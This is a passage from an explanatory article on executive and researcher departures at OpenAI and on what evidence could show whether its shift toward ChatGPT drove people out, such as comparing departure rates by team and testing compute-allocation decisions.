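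The shift to ChatGPT does not easily explain the commercial departures, because these executives ran the side of the company that researchers thought was winning. Lightcap, a former chief operating officer who had joined in 2018, said he believed in OpenAI "more than ever". The chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, left in August, and OpenAI named her successor. An anonymous source told Axios, in *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, that the changes were a long-overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders. The source may have had an interest in saying so, but preparing for a stock-market listing is a good reason for a company to replace executives. The head of data centres also left after OpenAI divided most of his job among three other executives, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*.

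Two researchers' departures became public in November. The theoretical physicist Xi Yin said he was leaving OpenAI early to explore new directions, about five months after his hiring was reported. Wang Ruochen, who had led the development of ChatGPT's voice feature and worked on Sora and robotics, had reportedly returned to China, according to 凤凰网's *又一顶级华人研究员离职！人效比只有Anthropic一半，OpenAI后院起火* (2026). The article reports no complaint from either about computing power or research priorities.

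Not everyone who left OpenAI chose to go. In October the company parted ways with three researchers who it said had mishandled sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). A count based on LinkedIn profiles would not distinguish them from people who resigned over the company's strategy.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

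The most useful evidence would be departure rates by team before and after the summer of 2025. Suppose 400 researchers worked on language models and 100 on other subjects, and 15% of each group left in the year before the shift. If the shift drove people out, the rate might stay at 15% among the language-model researchers and rise to 30% among the others. If better offers were the main cause, the rate should rise at least as much among language-model researchers, because rival labs want them most. If neither rate changed, the three departures the FT named would look like ordinary turnover.

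Outsiders could try a rough version of this with the names on OpenAI's technical papers. Zeki did something similar with DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold2, its system for predicting protein shapes, and found that 13 of the 29 authors had left. Comparing the people who built Sora with those who built a language model of the same age would show whether video researchers left sooner. The groups would be small, so a few friends who left together to start a company could distort the result.

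OpenAI could run a better test with the list of about 300 projects that Chen and Pachocki rank. Researchers whose projects narrowly missed getting compute were probably much like those whose projects narrowly got it. If many more of the researchers who missed out resigned within a year, the refusals were probably a cause. OpenAI could then check whether it had refused them to favour language models or because it doubted their ideas. This test can't be run from public profiles, because they don't show whose requests OpenAI turned down.
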